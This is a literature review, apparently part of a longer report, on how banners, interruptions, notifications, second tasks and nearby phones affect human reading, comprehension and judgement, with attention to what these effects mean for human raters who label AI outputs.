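How much objects beside a text distract readers seems to depend largely on where readers expect advertisements. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* notes that people searching a page tend not to look at advertisements, especially those above the main content or to the right of it. This habit helps people ignore irrelevant material, but it could also make a rater overlook a useful instruction in the right-hand column.

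It isn't clear that people can ignore banners without being slowed down or having to work harder. In the first of two experiments in *High-Cost Banner Blindness* (Burke, Hornof and colleagues, 2005), 12 adults looked for a four-letter word among 19 others, with two banners on the screen. The banners were static advertisements, animated advertisements, bright rectangles with large text that flashed from side to side, or blank. Average search times ranged from 4.8 seconds with the animated advertisements to 5.8 seconds with the blank banners, but they did not differ reliably. However, a word took about 75% longer to find when it was directly between two banners of flashing text, and people said the flashing text made the task more work.

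In the second experiment, people searched for news headlines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They rarely looked at the banner advertisements, but both static and animated ones slowed them down. Afterwards they remembered few of the banners, and fewer of the animated ones than the static ones. A banner could therefore slow a rater who neither looks at it nor remembers it, and recording when the rater's eyes leave the text would not reveal the delay.

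People looked at advertisements more readily in the experiments reported in *The Impact of Salient Advertisements on Reading and Attention on Web Pages* (Simola, Kuisma and colleagues, 2011), which used real web pages with one advertisement above the text and another to its right. When people were reading for comprehension, they spent longest on the advertisements if the top one was still and the right-hand one was moving. In later experiments, the advertisements appeared suddenly at random times, and this timing affected when people first looked at them, particularly the one on the right. This fits the laboratory finding that objects that appear suddenly are hard to ignore. People looked at advertisements more often and for longer when browsing freely than when they had to understand the text.

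The results are compatible if people learn to ignore advertisements that are already there when a page loads, but not ones that appear while they are reading a sentence. Familiarity probably also matters. In an experiment on visual search, Theeuwes and Burger found that people could ignore a conspicuous distractor only if they knew what it would look like, and not if its appearance changed randomly.

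### Searching and reading beside a banner

Pasqualotti and Baccino (2014), in *Online advertisement*, showed 24 students in Paris web-like pages, each with a French news article of about 170 words and a tall banner to its right. On half of the 24 pages, the students had to find a particular word. On the other half, they had to read the article carefully and then write a short summary. The banner was static or animated, and it was 0, 40 or 80 pixels from the text. Even the most distant banner was close to the text, because 80 pixels is about 3 degrees of visual angle by the paper's conversion.

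The researchers expected animated banners to disrupt readers more than static ones, and near banners more than distant ones. They also expected the word search to suffer more than reading for comprehension. Earlier studies had suggested this, and load theory predicts it if reading for comprehension uses more perceptual capacity than the word search.

Animated banners disrupted the word search more than static ones did, but static banners were more disruptive when people read for comprehension. In the word search, people made an average of 237 fixations when the banner was animated and 159 when it was static, and they took longer to find the word when it was animated. When reading for comprehension, they made 223 fixations when the banner was static and 171 when it was animated, and they took longer when it was static. In each task, the average fixation was also about 8 milliseconds longer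 beside the more disruptive kind of banner.

The distance between the banner and the text had almost no effect. The paper's summary reports that the closest advertisements slowed down processing, but the length of fixations on the article did not vary with distance. Only fixations on the banner itself were longer when it touched the text.

Pasqualotti and Baccino conclude that advertisements hurt performance mostly when a task takes a lot of mental effort, as reading for comprehension does. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no test pages without banners for comparison. People may have read more slowly than normal beside static banners, or faster than normal beside animated ones. If anything, the type of banner mattered more in the word search, where the number of fixations differed by 78 between banner types, compared with 52 in reading.

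The students wrote summaries, but the paper reports no scores for them, so it doesn't support a claim about comprehension. The students who took longer beside static banners may have understood the articles just as well, or better.

The reversal between the tasks is unlikely to be pure chance, since the difference in fixations was statistically strong. But only 24 people took part, each saw two pages for every combination of task, banner and distance, and nobody had predicted the result. Pasqualotti and Baccino found nothing in earlier research to explain it, but they suggest that animated banners may be easier to ignore because they are more salient. This would fit the laboratory finding that people sometimes suppress the most conspicuous distractors most strongly, but it doesn't explain why the same banners were more disruptive in the word search. They also reverse the search results in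 their discussion, where they incorrectly report fewer and shorter fixations beside animated banners.

They also used a program to sort fixations into reading and scanning, and found more scanning beside static banners. But the program classified 51% of fixations as scanning when people were reading carefully and 52% when they were looking for a word. Because it barely distinguished these two tasks, its results can't show much about how banners change reading.

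After the experiment, 13 of the 24 participants said they had not paid attention to the banners or felt affected by them. Yet in the word search, these 13 averaged 241 fixations beside animated banners and 159 beside static ones, almost the same as the whole group. Asking raters whether a banner bothers them is therefore a poor way to find out whether it affects them.

### What happens to understanding

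Lan (2024), in *Reading online text content in the presence of visual distraction*, measured eye movements and comprehension as people read plain text or text beside a static picture, flashing text or an animated graphic. The animated graphic, and sometimes the flashing text, led to more and longer fixations, especially at the start of reading. Comprehension did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

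Lan, Liao and Kruger (2025), in *Do Advertisements Disrupt Reading?*, used the same three kinds of advertisement and reached a similar conclusion. The two studies may share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Readers went back over the text more often when the advertisements were more animated. Rare words take longer to read than common ones, and flashing text increased the difference, which suggests that it interfered with recognising words. Readers still understood the text well enough, and Lan and colleagues think the readers compensated by reading more carefully.

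*Effects of digital reading with on-screen distractions* (Ronconi and Mason, 2025) reports even less disruption. In the study, 54 university students read two science texts, one of them accompanied by static advertisements and social media notifications. The students looked at these only briefly. The distractions had no detectable effect on how the students read, how demanding they found the task or how much they understood.

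Children seem to be more vulnerable. In *Animated adverts impair children's online reading and text comprehension* (Holmberg, Holmqvist and Sandberg, 2015), 59 nine-year-olds read factual texts on a news site and answered multiple-choice questions. They understood less when the advertisements beside the text were animated rather than static. Animation also disrupted eye movements more in children who were bad at controlling their gaze.

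Distracting objects may slightly reduce adults' reading comprehension too. In *The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements*, Goldstein, Suri and colleagues tracked mouse movements to study how people read beside annoying advertisements. The Advertising Research Foundation's summary of the work, *The True Cost of Annoying Ads* (2015), reports that people took longer and answered comprehension questions slightly less accurately. The researchers chose advertisements that were irritating, whereas Ronconi and Mason used simple, static distractions of a kind students see every day.

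Re-reading may explain why distraction so often slows readers without reducing their comprehension. Vasilev, Liversedge and colleagues (2019) studied sound rather than visual distraction in *Reading Is Disrupted by Intelligible Background Speech*. They found that speech people could understand reduced their comprehension only when the experimenters prevented them from going back to earlier words. When people could re-read, they apparently made up for the disruption but took longer. If visual distractions work the same way, a rater whose task is about to expire has less chance to make up for them.

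The null results also do not rule out losses that matter to raters. Comprehension questions usually test whether someone has followed the text, and a reader can follow an answer without noticing that one date in it is wrong. A study with 54 participants may also miss a small drop that would add up over thousands of labels.

### Making judgements beside advertisements

In *Driven to Distraction* (2023), Azzopardi, Maxwell and colleagues tested a task closer to rating. They asked 102 people to search for news articles on four topics, save the relevant ones, and later recall examples from them, such as a tropical storm that had killed people. Each person did one search on a clean page and the others beside animated advertisements, sponsored links or recommended articles.

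Distractors did not make people detectably worse at deciding which articles were relevant. Independent assessors judged 73% of the articles people saved on the clean page to be relevant, compared with 72% beside recommendations, 73% beside sponsored links and 77% beside animated advertisements. The differences could easily be due to chance. But people recalled 3.8 examples after using the clean page and about three after using any of the other pages.

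This gap may matter for a rater who reads one response and has to remember it while reading the next. But part of the gap may not be due to forgetting. On pages with distractors, people also recalled an average of about half a distractor each, and when Azzopardi and colleagues added these to the examples, the totals no longer differed significantly. They interpret this as distractors taking up part of a limited capacity. Alternatively, people may stop after listing three or four things of any kind.

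The distractors had clearer effects on how people felt. On a six-point scale, people rated their ability to concentrate at 4.4 on the clean page and 3.4 beside animated advertisements, while annoyance rose from 2.5 to 3.8. The share of relevant articles hardly changed, although the ratings alone would have suggested that judgements got worse.

Effects on speed were more limited. People took about 3.6 seconds longer to make their first click beside animated advertisements than on the clean page, but the total time per task did not differ reliably. The paper also reports that people who clicked on a distractor lost about two minutes, although they spent less than 20 seconds looking at it. Only ten people clicked on one, and the difference between their task time and that of the others was not statistically significant. People who click on sponsored links may also search more slowly in general.

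The experiment closest to paid rating is in *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2013). First, 141 people rated animated advertisements and static versions of them. The 21 most annoying were all animated, and the 24 least annoying were all static. The researchers then hired 1,223 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to label emails as spam, personal, work or shopping. They randomly assigned the workers to see annoying advertisements, harmless ones or none in the margins. The workers earned 0.2 to 0.6 cents per email and could stop whenever they liked.

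Overall, workers labelled 91% of emails correctly. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher with harmless advertisements, and 3 points higher with no advertisements, than with annoying ones. The change in errors was proportionally larger, since workers got roughly 10% of emails wrong beside annoying advertisements and 7 or 8% wrong otherwise. Higher pay made no detectable difference to accuracy.

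Annoying advertisements also made people stop sooner. Workers went through about 19% more emails beside harmless advertisements than beside annoying ones, and 25% more with no advertisements. This makes accuracy harder to compare, because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups. For example, if annoying advertisements drove away the least patient workers, those who remained may have been unusually careful, and the true loss of accuracy would be larger than measured. Another 166 people left before labelling any emails, so they had no accuracy score.

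Random assignment still makes this good evidence that content in the margin can affect the labels a company receives. It doesn't show that attentional capture was responsible. The annoying advertisements combined movement with ugly design and signs of a scam, and Goldstein and colleagues suggest that workers may have either found it harder to concentrate or cared less about the work. The share of correct labels also doesn't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. An email is usually simpler to judge than two long chatbot responses, so the effect may differ in size for raters.

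## Second tasks and interruptions

A rater can ignore a banner, but a reviewer's question in Slack or a better-paid task calls for a response. Responding while still reading causes dual-task interference. The main theories of this interference are based on tasks that take less than a second.

### The central bottleneck

When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is almost always slow. In 1931 Telford named this delay the *psychological refractory period*, after the brief period when a nerve cell that has just fired doesn't respond normally. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed several decades of research on the delay.

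In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses one of two keys depending on its pitch. A moment later a letter appears, and the person names it as quickly as possible. The closer together the tone and the letter, the longer the person takes to name the letter. The delay occurs even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, and when people answer one with the voice and the other with a hand or foot, so it can't simply come from having one pair of eyes or hands.

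Pashler's explanation is a *central bottleneck*. Divide each task into perceiving the signal (A), deciding how to respond (B) and making the response (C). Perceiving and responding can overlap with any part of the other task, but people can make only one decision at a time. Suppose the letter appears s milliseconds after the tone. The person can't start deciding about the letter before perceiving it, which takes A2. The decision about the tone must also be over, and it ends A1 + B1 − s milliseconds after the letter appears. The later of these two moments sets the start of the decision, so the response time to the letter is

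RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − s, A2) + B2 + C2

If perceiving takes 100 milliseconds in both tasks, deciding takes 200 and responding takes 100, then naming the letter alone takes 400 milliseconds. When the tone and the letter arrive together, s is 0 and the decision about the letter can't start until the decision about the tone ends at 300 milliseconds, so RT2 is 300 + 200 + 100 = 600. When the letter comes 300 milliseconds after the tone, the decision about the tone is already over, and RT2 is 100 + 200 + 100 = 400. The delay disappears once the gap reaches 200 milliseconds. Below that, shortening the gap by a millisecond adds a millisecond to the response time, and real data often come close to this pattern.

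Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with a single teller. A customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while waiting in line loses no time, because the teller is busy with someone else. Similarly, a faint letter that takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive should leave RT2 at 600 milliseconds when the signals arrive together, but raise it from 400 to 450 milliseconds when they are 300 milliseconds apart. Several experiments found that a faint signal adds less delay when the tasks overlap.

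A harder decision about the second signal should delay the response to it by the same amount, whatever the gap between the two signals. McCann and Johnston found this when they scrambled the match between shapes and keys, which added about 60 milliseconds at both short and long gaps. Pashler and Christian lengthened the response to the first signal from one key press to three. The three presses took 489 milliseconds longer than one, but delayed the spoken response to the second signal by only 64 milliseconds.

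How much a second task interferes with a rater's work depends largely on which mental operations have to wait for that task. Recognising familiar letters mostly doesn't have to wait, since people could search a briefly shown display for a green T almost as accurately while deciding about a tone. De Jong and Sweet found larger losses in similar experiments, especially when people put great emphasis on responding quickly to the first signal. Retrieving something from memory does have to wait, and so, it seems, do comparing two boxes of nearly equal width and mentally rotating a letter. A rater composing an answer in Slack may therefore still recognise the words of a response but be unable to compare what they say with the other response. Comparison is a large part of what raters do, but applying results from tones and boxes to it is a big extrapolation.

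People respond more slowly even when the two signals are too far apart for the bottleneck to matter, apparently because they have to keep two sets of instructions ready. In 1927 Jersild had people alternate between two operations on the same kind of material, such as reading a number aloud and adding six to it. Alternating slowed them by hundreds of milliseconds each time, and labelers who switch between tasks may be slowed similarly.

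### Sharing capacity

Many psychologists have preferred a different account, in which people divide a limited mental capacity between tasks. In 1973, Kahneman set out a version with a single pool of capacity. A person can give more of it to one task and less to the other, and performance on both gets worse when the tasks together need more capacity than the person has.

The numbers above show why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose that only deciding uses capacity and that the person splits it equally between a tone and a letter that arrive together. Each decision then takes 400 milliseconds instead of 200, and both responses come after 600. If there is a bottleneck and the person decides about the tone first, the response to the letter still comes after 600 milliseconds, but the response to the tone comes after 400.

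In most experiments the response to the tone is hardly delayed. But the experimenters usually told people to give the tone task priority, so people may have chosen to give it all their capacity. Pashler ran an experiment in which people had to treat both tasks as equally important. Some held back one response and made both together, but most people clearly did one task and then the other, as the bottleneck theory predicts. Pashler accepts that a single experiment can't rule out the possibility that people share capacity between tasks.

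In 2001 Schumacher and colleagues reported that, with enough practice and incentive, people could combine a spoken task with a manual one with very little loss of performance. Other researchers have found that the delay persists in some pairs of tasks even after long training. Raters get plenty of practice, but each item brings new text, so they can't learn a fixed response as people can to a tone.

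Pashler argues that rapid alternation between tasks can look like sharing attention between them at the same time. For example, a driver who is talking gives the conversation less attention when traffic gets heavy, and switching quickly between the two tasks can produce this gradual trade-off. Two households can likewise share a plumber for a day, although the plumber is only ever at one house at a time. An overseer who seems to follow several agents at once may also be taking them in turn. Alternation can even seem to leave performance on both tasks unharmed, because when each task needs only occasional decisions, a person can attend to one during the gaps in the other.

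Raters who alternate between two tasks would probably make different labeling errors from raters who divide their capacity between them. A rater who alternates may read most of a response properly but pass over a few sentences without thinking about them, while one who divides capacity would read everything less thoroughly. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases by planting errors at known places in the text and recording what the rater was doing when they reached each one, but they can't do so just by counting wrong labels.

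### Reading while listening, watching or typing

The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several kinds of mental capacity instead of one. In his theory of *multiple resources*, people use different resources for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial material, and for thinking and responding. Two tasks interfere when they need the same resource and interfere little when they don't. The theory makes clearer predictions than one with a single capacity, but researchers can always propose another resource when two tasks interfere less than expected.

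Theories of attention make different predictions about a rater who reads while someone talks on a video call. If all capacity comes from one pool, the conversation should do more harm when the text or the talk is difficult. Multiple resource theory predicts less interference than a second text would cause, because one task uses the eyes and the other the ears, but some conflict remains because both involve words. The bottleneck account predicts that hearing the speech interferes little with reading until the rater thinks about what it means or what to answer.

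The background speech experiments by Vasilev and colleagues give some support to the idea of a conflict over words. English speech made English speakers re-read more than silence did, but speech in Mandarin, which they didn't understand, did not. However, psychologists have also proposed that tasks disrupt each other through *cross-talk*, in which similar content gets mixed up, and this would produce much the same result.

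A rater who watches a video while reading can't look directly at both. Multiple resource theory also predicts that captions should disrupt reading more than pictures without words. Bottleneck theory predicts little loss beyond the time spent looking away, as long as the rater has nothing to decide about the video. If attention is a single pool, a rater who is still thinking about an absorbing video could also understand less after looking back at the text.

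All three accounts predict that typing a message will interfere with the rater's work, but for different reasons. In the bottleneck account, finding words and choosing what to say should delay judgement, while familiar key presses should hardly matter. Pashler notes that tapping a finger has almost no effect on mental work such as counting backwards by sevens. If all tasks draw on one pool of capacity, even fluent typing could take a little away from reading. The multiple-resources account predicts that writing a message should disrupt reading more than rearranging windows would, because rearranging windows is largely spatial.

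None of these theories predicts how many more errors the rater will make. The experiments mostly measured delays of a fraction of a second, and a rater with enough time can wait that long and judge just as well.

### Losing one's place

A phone call might interrupt a rater who has found a wrong date in one response and is checking whether the other repeats it. In Altmann and Trafton's 2002 *memory for goals* model, the goal of checking the date has a level of activation in memory. Using or rehearsing the goal raises its activation, which otherwise fades. After the call, the rater has to retrieve the goal while newer ones, such as a request made during the call, compete with it.

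A cue, such as a cursor left beside the date, can help people resume a task after an interruption, and so can a moment to prepare beforehand. Trafton and colleagues found in 2003 that people returned to a computer task faster if they had a warning before the interruption. Researchers measure this with the *resumption lag*, the time between the end of the interruption and the next action on the main task.

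Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still do harm. They taught 300 students seven steps in an order that spelled UNRAVEL. Each screen showed a letter and a digit, and each step required a different judgement about them. At U, the student had to say whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R, whether one was red or yellow. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so the experimenters could see which step the student thought came next and separate *sequence errors* (doing the wrong step) from wrong answers at the right step.

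About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box before continuing. After typing four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they did the wrong step next 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. After typing two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The interruptions increased these errors only on the first step afterwards, and they didn't make students more likely to answer wrongly when they did the right step.

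The shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task, so the passing of time can't fully explain its effect. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the current step normally helps activate the next one, and that switching attention stops it from doing so. After a 4.4-second interruption, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip the next one, whereas in uninterrupted work they skipped steps more often than they repeated them.

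A rater could miss a scoring criterion in the same way and still judge the others as well as before. But a form with ticked boxes shows where the rater left off, which the UNRAVEL screen did not. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier experiments, many of which used more informative displays, usually found that people took longer to resume but did not make more errors. They also cite cases in which interruptions reduced errors, perhaps because a break counteracts the decline in attention during monotonous work.

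### Interruptions to writing and reading

The steps in UNRAVEL are self-contained, so students lost little by thinking about something else between them. Writing depends more on keeping a line of thought. *Stop Interrupting Me! Distractions Kill Writing Quality* (Foroughi, 2014) describes two experiments in which students had 12 minutes to outline an essay and 12 minutes to write it. Each student wrote one essay without interruptions, one with interruptions while outlining and one with interruptions while writing. Students were interrupted three times per interrupted essay, each time to work on unrelated problems for 60 seconds.

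According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity*, about 50 students took part across the two experiments. They got back the time they lost to interruptions, so they always spent equally long on the essay itself. Two graders who didn't know when the interruptions had occurred scored the essays from 0 to 6. Interruptions at either stage lowered scores by about half a point.

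Students wrote fewer words when interrupted while writing, but not when interrupted while outlining, so shorter essays can't explain the whole loss in quality. A shortage of time can't explain it either. In the second experiment, students had up to 20 minutes to write and all finished early, but the difference in quality was the same.

Reading is closer to what raters do, and early experiments suggested that interruptions hardly affect it. In the 1980s, Glanzer and colleagues interrupted people between sentences and found that they read the next sentence more slowly but remembered the text just as well. Ericsson and Kintsch later explained this with a theory of *long-term working memory*. They argued that skilled readers quickly store what they read in long-term memory and need only a cue to recover it after an interruption. On this view, people can stop reading for more than 30 seconds without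 understanding the text any less.

In *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension* (2015), Foroughi, Werner and colleagues note that readers could answer each question in earlier studies from a single line of text. Their own comprehension questions required readers to connect information from different parts of a passage, for instance to work out the author's attitude. They ran three experiments, each with 24 students, using passages from a university entrance test. The students read one paragraph at a time and, in some conditions, did 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs.

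In the first experiment, students answered an average of 9.0 out of 16 questions correctly after interruptions and 10.8 without them. The second experiment added questions about whether the passage had stated a particular fact. Interruptions reduced average comprehension scores from 5.4 to 4.4 out of 8, but students averaged about 6.5 correct answers to the factual questions with or without interruptions.

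An interrupted rater might therefore remember a claim in a response but not notice that it contradicts an earlier paragraph. Quality checks that test recall of isolated facts would not detect this kind of error.

The third experiment inserted 15 seconds of blank screen before each interruption, and the harm disappeared. Students got 5.6 comprehension questions right with the pause, about the same as without interruptions, and 4.5 when the arithmetic started at once. Foroughi and colleagues think the pause gave readers time to connect what they had just read, or perhaps to form a mental bookmark. In *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, Delaney and Ericsson (2016) replied that long-term working memory can also account for these findings. Whichever theory is right, the results suggest that a rater should finish thinking about a paragraph before opening a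 message.

No student scored higher with interruptions in the first reading experiment, and Foroughi reports the same for both essay experiments. This uniformity is surprising, because with so few questions and different passages in each condition, chance alone would normally give some students a higher score after interruptions. The direction of the effect is plausible, but another group needs to confirm its size in a larger experiment. The students also saw only one paragraph at a time, whereas a rater can usually scroll back and re-read.

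Time pressure may make interruptions more harmful. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma found in 2006 that interruptions didn't affect memory for statements in a text when people read at their own pace, but did when they had to read very fast. People with low working memory capacity may also be more vulnerable. Foroughi (2016), in *Do Interruptions Affect Writing and Reading?*, reports that interruptions impaired their recognition of what the text said.

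Poorer understanding doesn't always lead to a worse choice. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* describes an experiment in which people gathered information before choosing between options. Interrupting them didn't make their choices worse overall or change how they gathered information. They seem to have remembered some of what they saw before the interruption and combined it with what they saw afterwards. An interrupted rater may do just as well when one response is clearly better, but forgetting matters more in close comparisons, which depend on more details.

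### Notifications

A notification can disrupt work even if nobody opens it. In *Attention hijacked*, Fournier, Fournel and colleagues (2026) gave people the Stroop task, in which they name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word's meaning. If "blue" is printed in red, the correct answer is "red". Smartphone-style notifications appeared on the same computer screen.

*New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiment separated the notification's appearance from its meaning. The 180 students formed three equal groups. The first group believed that the researchers had connected their phones to the computer and that the notifications were their own. The second saw readable notifications but knew they belonged to someone else. The third saw blurred, illegible notifications that moved in the same way.

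Notifications slowed students' responses for about seven seconds in all three groups, so something suddenly appearing was enough to disrupt them. The slowing was greatest when students thought the messages were their own, and messages they felt a stronger urge to check caused longer delays. How many notifications students usually received and how often they checked their phones predicted the effect better than their total screen time did.

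Students continued to respond more slowly than usual for seven seconds, but they lost much less time than that. People in the PreferRead dataset took about a third of a second per word, so seven seconds would cover just over 20 words. A rater might read those words more slowly, or take in less of them, and then recover. The Stroop task doesn't involve connecting paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a brief disturbance weakens understanding of a text. The effects of dozens of notifications over a shift could add up, although laboratory research on distractors suggests that people may react less to kinds they see often.

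Sounds can have a similar effect. In *The hidden cost of a smartphone*, Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues (2022) had people identify letters while hearing either phone notifications or other sounds, and people responded more slowly when the sound was a notification. *Emotion-related impulsivity moderates the cognitive interference effect of smartphone availability* distinguishes interruptions set off by alerts from those people start themselves, for instance out of boredom. Switching off notifications prevents only the first kind, and a rater doing repetitive work may often get bored.

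Greenfield, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension*, set out to test whether notifications affect reading. Thirty-seven children took one reading test with their phone on and face up beside them and another after handing it to a researcher. They got 89% of the answers right with the phone and 87% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

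But 28 of the 37 children received no notifications during the test, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of getting one. It is better evidence about having a phone nearby, though the test mainly required children to pick the right word at various points in a story. The interruption experiments suggest that questions that require readers to connect distant parts of a text might be more sensitive. Greenfield and colleagues also think that taking the phones away may have made some children anxious and hidden a benefit of working without them.

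Across a wider group of 106 children, those who owned phones had slightly lower reading scores. Families decided who got a phone, so this correlation doesn't show that owning one caused the difference.

### A phone on the desk

In 2017 Ward and colleagues made a stronger claim, that a phone can impair thinking just by being nearby. In their experiments, people kept their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. Those with phones nearby did worse on tests of working memory and reasoning, whether or not the phone was switched on. Ward and colleagues called this *brain drain* and attributed it to people using up limited mental resources to keep their attention off the phone.

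*Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (Böttger, Poschik and Zierer, 2023) combined 43 effects from 22 studies. On average, phones lowered performance by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.24). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with a phone would do about as well as someone at the 44th percentile of those without one. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations on memory tests but only 0.07 on attention tests, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

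Böttger and colleagues conclude that their analysis essentially confirms the brain drain effect, but it gives only weak support to the claim about a phone's mere presence. They combined studies of people using phones with studies in which a phone only lay nearby. They also appear to have treated all 43 effects as independent although some came from the same study, which probably makes the confidence interval too narrow. The results varied from 0.39 standard deviations in the Asian studies to 0.03 in the North American ones, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

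Attempts to repeat the finding have often failed. Ruiz Pardo and Minda used the tasks and phone locations from Ward and colleagues' second experiment and found no differences between locations. Hartmann and colleagues found no overall effect on short-term memory or on remembering to do something later. Canale and colleagues found in one experiment that phones impaired performance only when switched on, which would suggest that the possibility of receiving a message matters more than the phone's presence.

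Positive results also continue to appear. Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg (2023), in *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance*, gave 42 students a test that involved crossing out certain letters among similar ones. The students took the test at home during a video call, half with a switched-off phone on the desk and half with it outside the room. Those with the phone on the desk did worse. But each group had only 21 students, so a few unusually quick or slow ones could change the result considerably.

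Christodoulou and Roussos (2025), in *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, tested 144 young adults and found no significant effect of a phone's presence on attention. They chose their sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting the smaller difference, they would have needed about 1,600 people in two equal groups.

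## How divided attention changes a judgement

Distraction can change a rater's verdict as well as delay it. A distracted rater may miss part of the text, believe claims that deserve doubt, fail to think of objections, or favour whichever response they happened to look at longer. Only the first of these effects has been tested repeatedly on texts of several paragraphs. Evidence for the other three comes mainly from studies that used single sentences, short crime reports, spoken messages and pictures of food.

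### Missed and forgotten content

An error can't influence a rater who never reads it. Suppose a careful rater rejects 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, and distraction makes the same rater miss the flawed passage a quarter of the time. Without that passage, a flawed output looks like a sound one, so the rater rejects it only 20% of the time. If H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate and m the share of flaws missed, the new hit rate is

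H′ = (1 − m)H + mF = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

Sound outputs have no flaw to miss, so F stays at 0.20. The lower hit rate alone reduces sensitivity and raises the criterion. The rater now appears more lenient, but still requires as much evidence of a flaw as before to reject an output. A company that saw the change in its data might wrongly conclude that the rater had stopped caring.

A similar calculation applies when raters compare two responses. If a rater picks the better response 80% of the time when they read the decisive passage and guesses when they miss it, missing it in a quarter of pairs lowers their accuracy to 72.5%.

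There is fairly good evidence that distraction reduces what people take in. In experiments, Foroughi and colleagues found that interruptions lowered comprehension, and Azzopardi and colleagues found that searchers recalled fewer examples from articles when the page contained distractors. *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* reviewed 49 studies and found that multitasking harmed cognitive outcomes, especially when people had little control over the media they were using. A rater has less control over a live call, for example, than over a video that can be paused. Shen, in *Distractions in digital reading*, combined 32 studies of distraction during digital reading, but still describes knowledge of its effect on comprehension as limited.

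It is less clear how often the loss changes a verdict. Azzopardi's searchers picked relevant articles just as well when distracted. People may form an overall impression as they read and keep it after forgetting the details behind it. That would protect a rater who scores one response at a time, but it wouldn't help much when the choice depends on whether the second response repeats a particular mistake from the first.

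### Belief under load

Descartes thought that people could understand a claim without believing it, and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim meant believing it at first, and that rejecting it took a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert saw that distraction could help test which view was right. If rejecting a claim takes extra effort, distracted people should go on believing false claims but judge true ones as well as usual.

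In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the effect of interruption using made-up translations such as "a monishna is a star". After reading a statement, people learned whether it was true or false, and sometimes another task interrupted them at that moment. According to Read the Sequences' online essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, people later identified 55% of true statements correctly without an interruption and 58% with one, while for false statements the share fell from 55% to 35%.

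Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tried a more realistic task in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). People acted as trial judges and read two crime reports aloud as the text moved across a screen. True statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other milder. Half the readers also had to watch a stream of digits below the text and press a button whenever a 5 appeared.

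The readers then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years. Those who had searched for digits gave an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 when they made it seem milder. The other readers gave 7.03 and 6.03 years. The false statements shifted the average by more than five years among the readers who searched for digits, but by only one year among the rest. In a third experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read false information about.

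If this happens to raters, busy raters will accept more false claims. But red text marked the statements Gilbert's readers should disregard, while a rater has to work out which claims are false. The experiments tested whether busy people can use a warning, and are weaker evidence of whether they can spot an error themselves.

Edgar Erdfelder and Lena Nadarevic argued in 2013 that Gilbert's way of scoring memory was misleading, because people who forget whether a statement was true can still guess. Suppose people remember the label on 40% of statements and otherwise guess "true" half the time. They will correctly label 70% of both true and false statements (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50). Suppose an interruption then cuts their memory to 20% for both kinds, and they guess "true" 65% of the time. They will correctly label 72% of the true statements (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.65) but only 48% of the false ones (0.20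 + 0.80 × 0.35). The interruption would seem to have affected only false statements, although memory for both kinds got worse by the same amount.

In 2019 Nadarevic and Erdfelder published two experiments that estimated memory and guessing separately. In the first, 65 students read trivia statements such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain", each followed for three seconds by the label "true", "false" or "uncertain". For one group, a picture of a woman or a boy appeared beside the label, rather like a notification, and the students had to press a key to show which it was. This group later remembered both "true" and "false" labels less well than the control group. They recognised the statements themselves about as well as the control group did, having read them before the picture appeared.

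The second experiment tested 86 students with made-up translations like Gilbert's. In the raw scores, as in Gilbert's, interrupted students did worse on false statements but not on true ones. After correcting for guessing, however, Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the interruption had impaired memory only for "true" labels, the opposite of what Gilbert's theory predicts. In both experiments, interrupted students were more inclined to guess "true".

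Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, also suspected that people were guessing. People had to give an answer as soon as each trial began and update it if they changed their minds. When they could answer only "true" or "false", they leaned towards "true" at first. When they could also say they were unsure, this early bias disappeared.

Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, combined this idea with distraction. About 80 students watched eight-second silent clips of people talking, and after each one the screen showed whether the speaker had lied. On some trials, a tone sounded while the answer was on the screen, and the students had to press a key. Later, they had to remember who had lied. Students who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" called 56% of speakers honest after an interruption and 47% otherwise. Among those who could also answer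 "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48% with unsure answers excluded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

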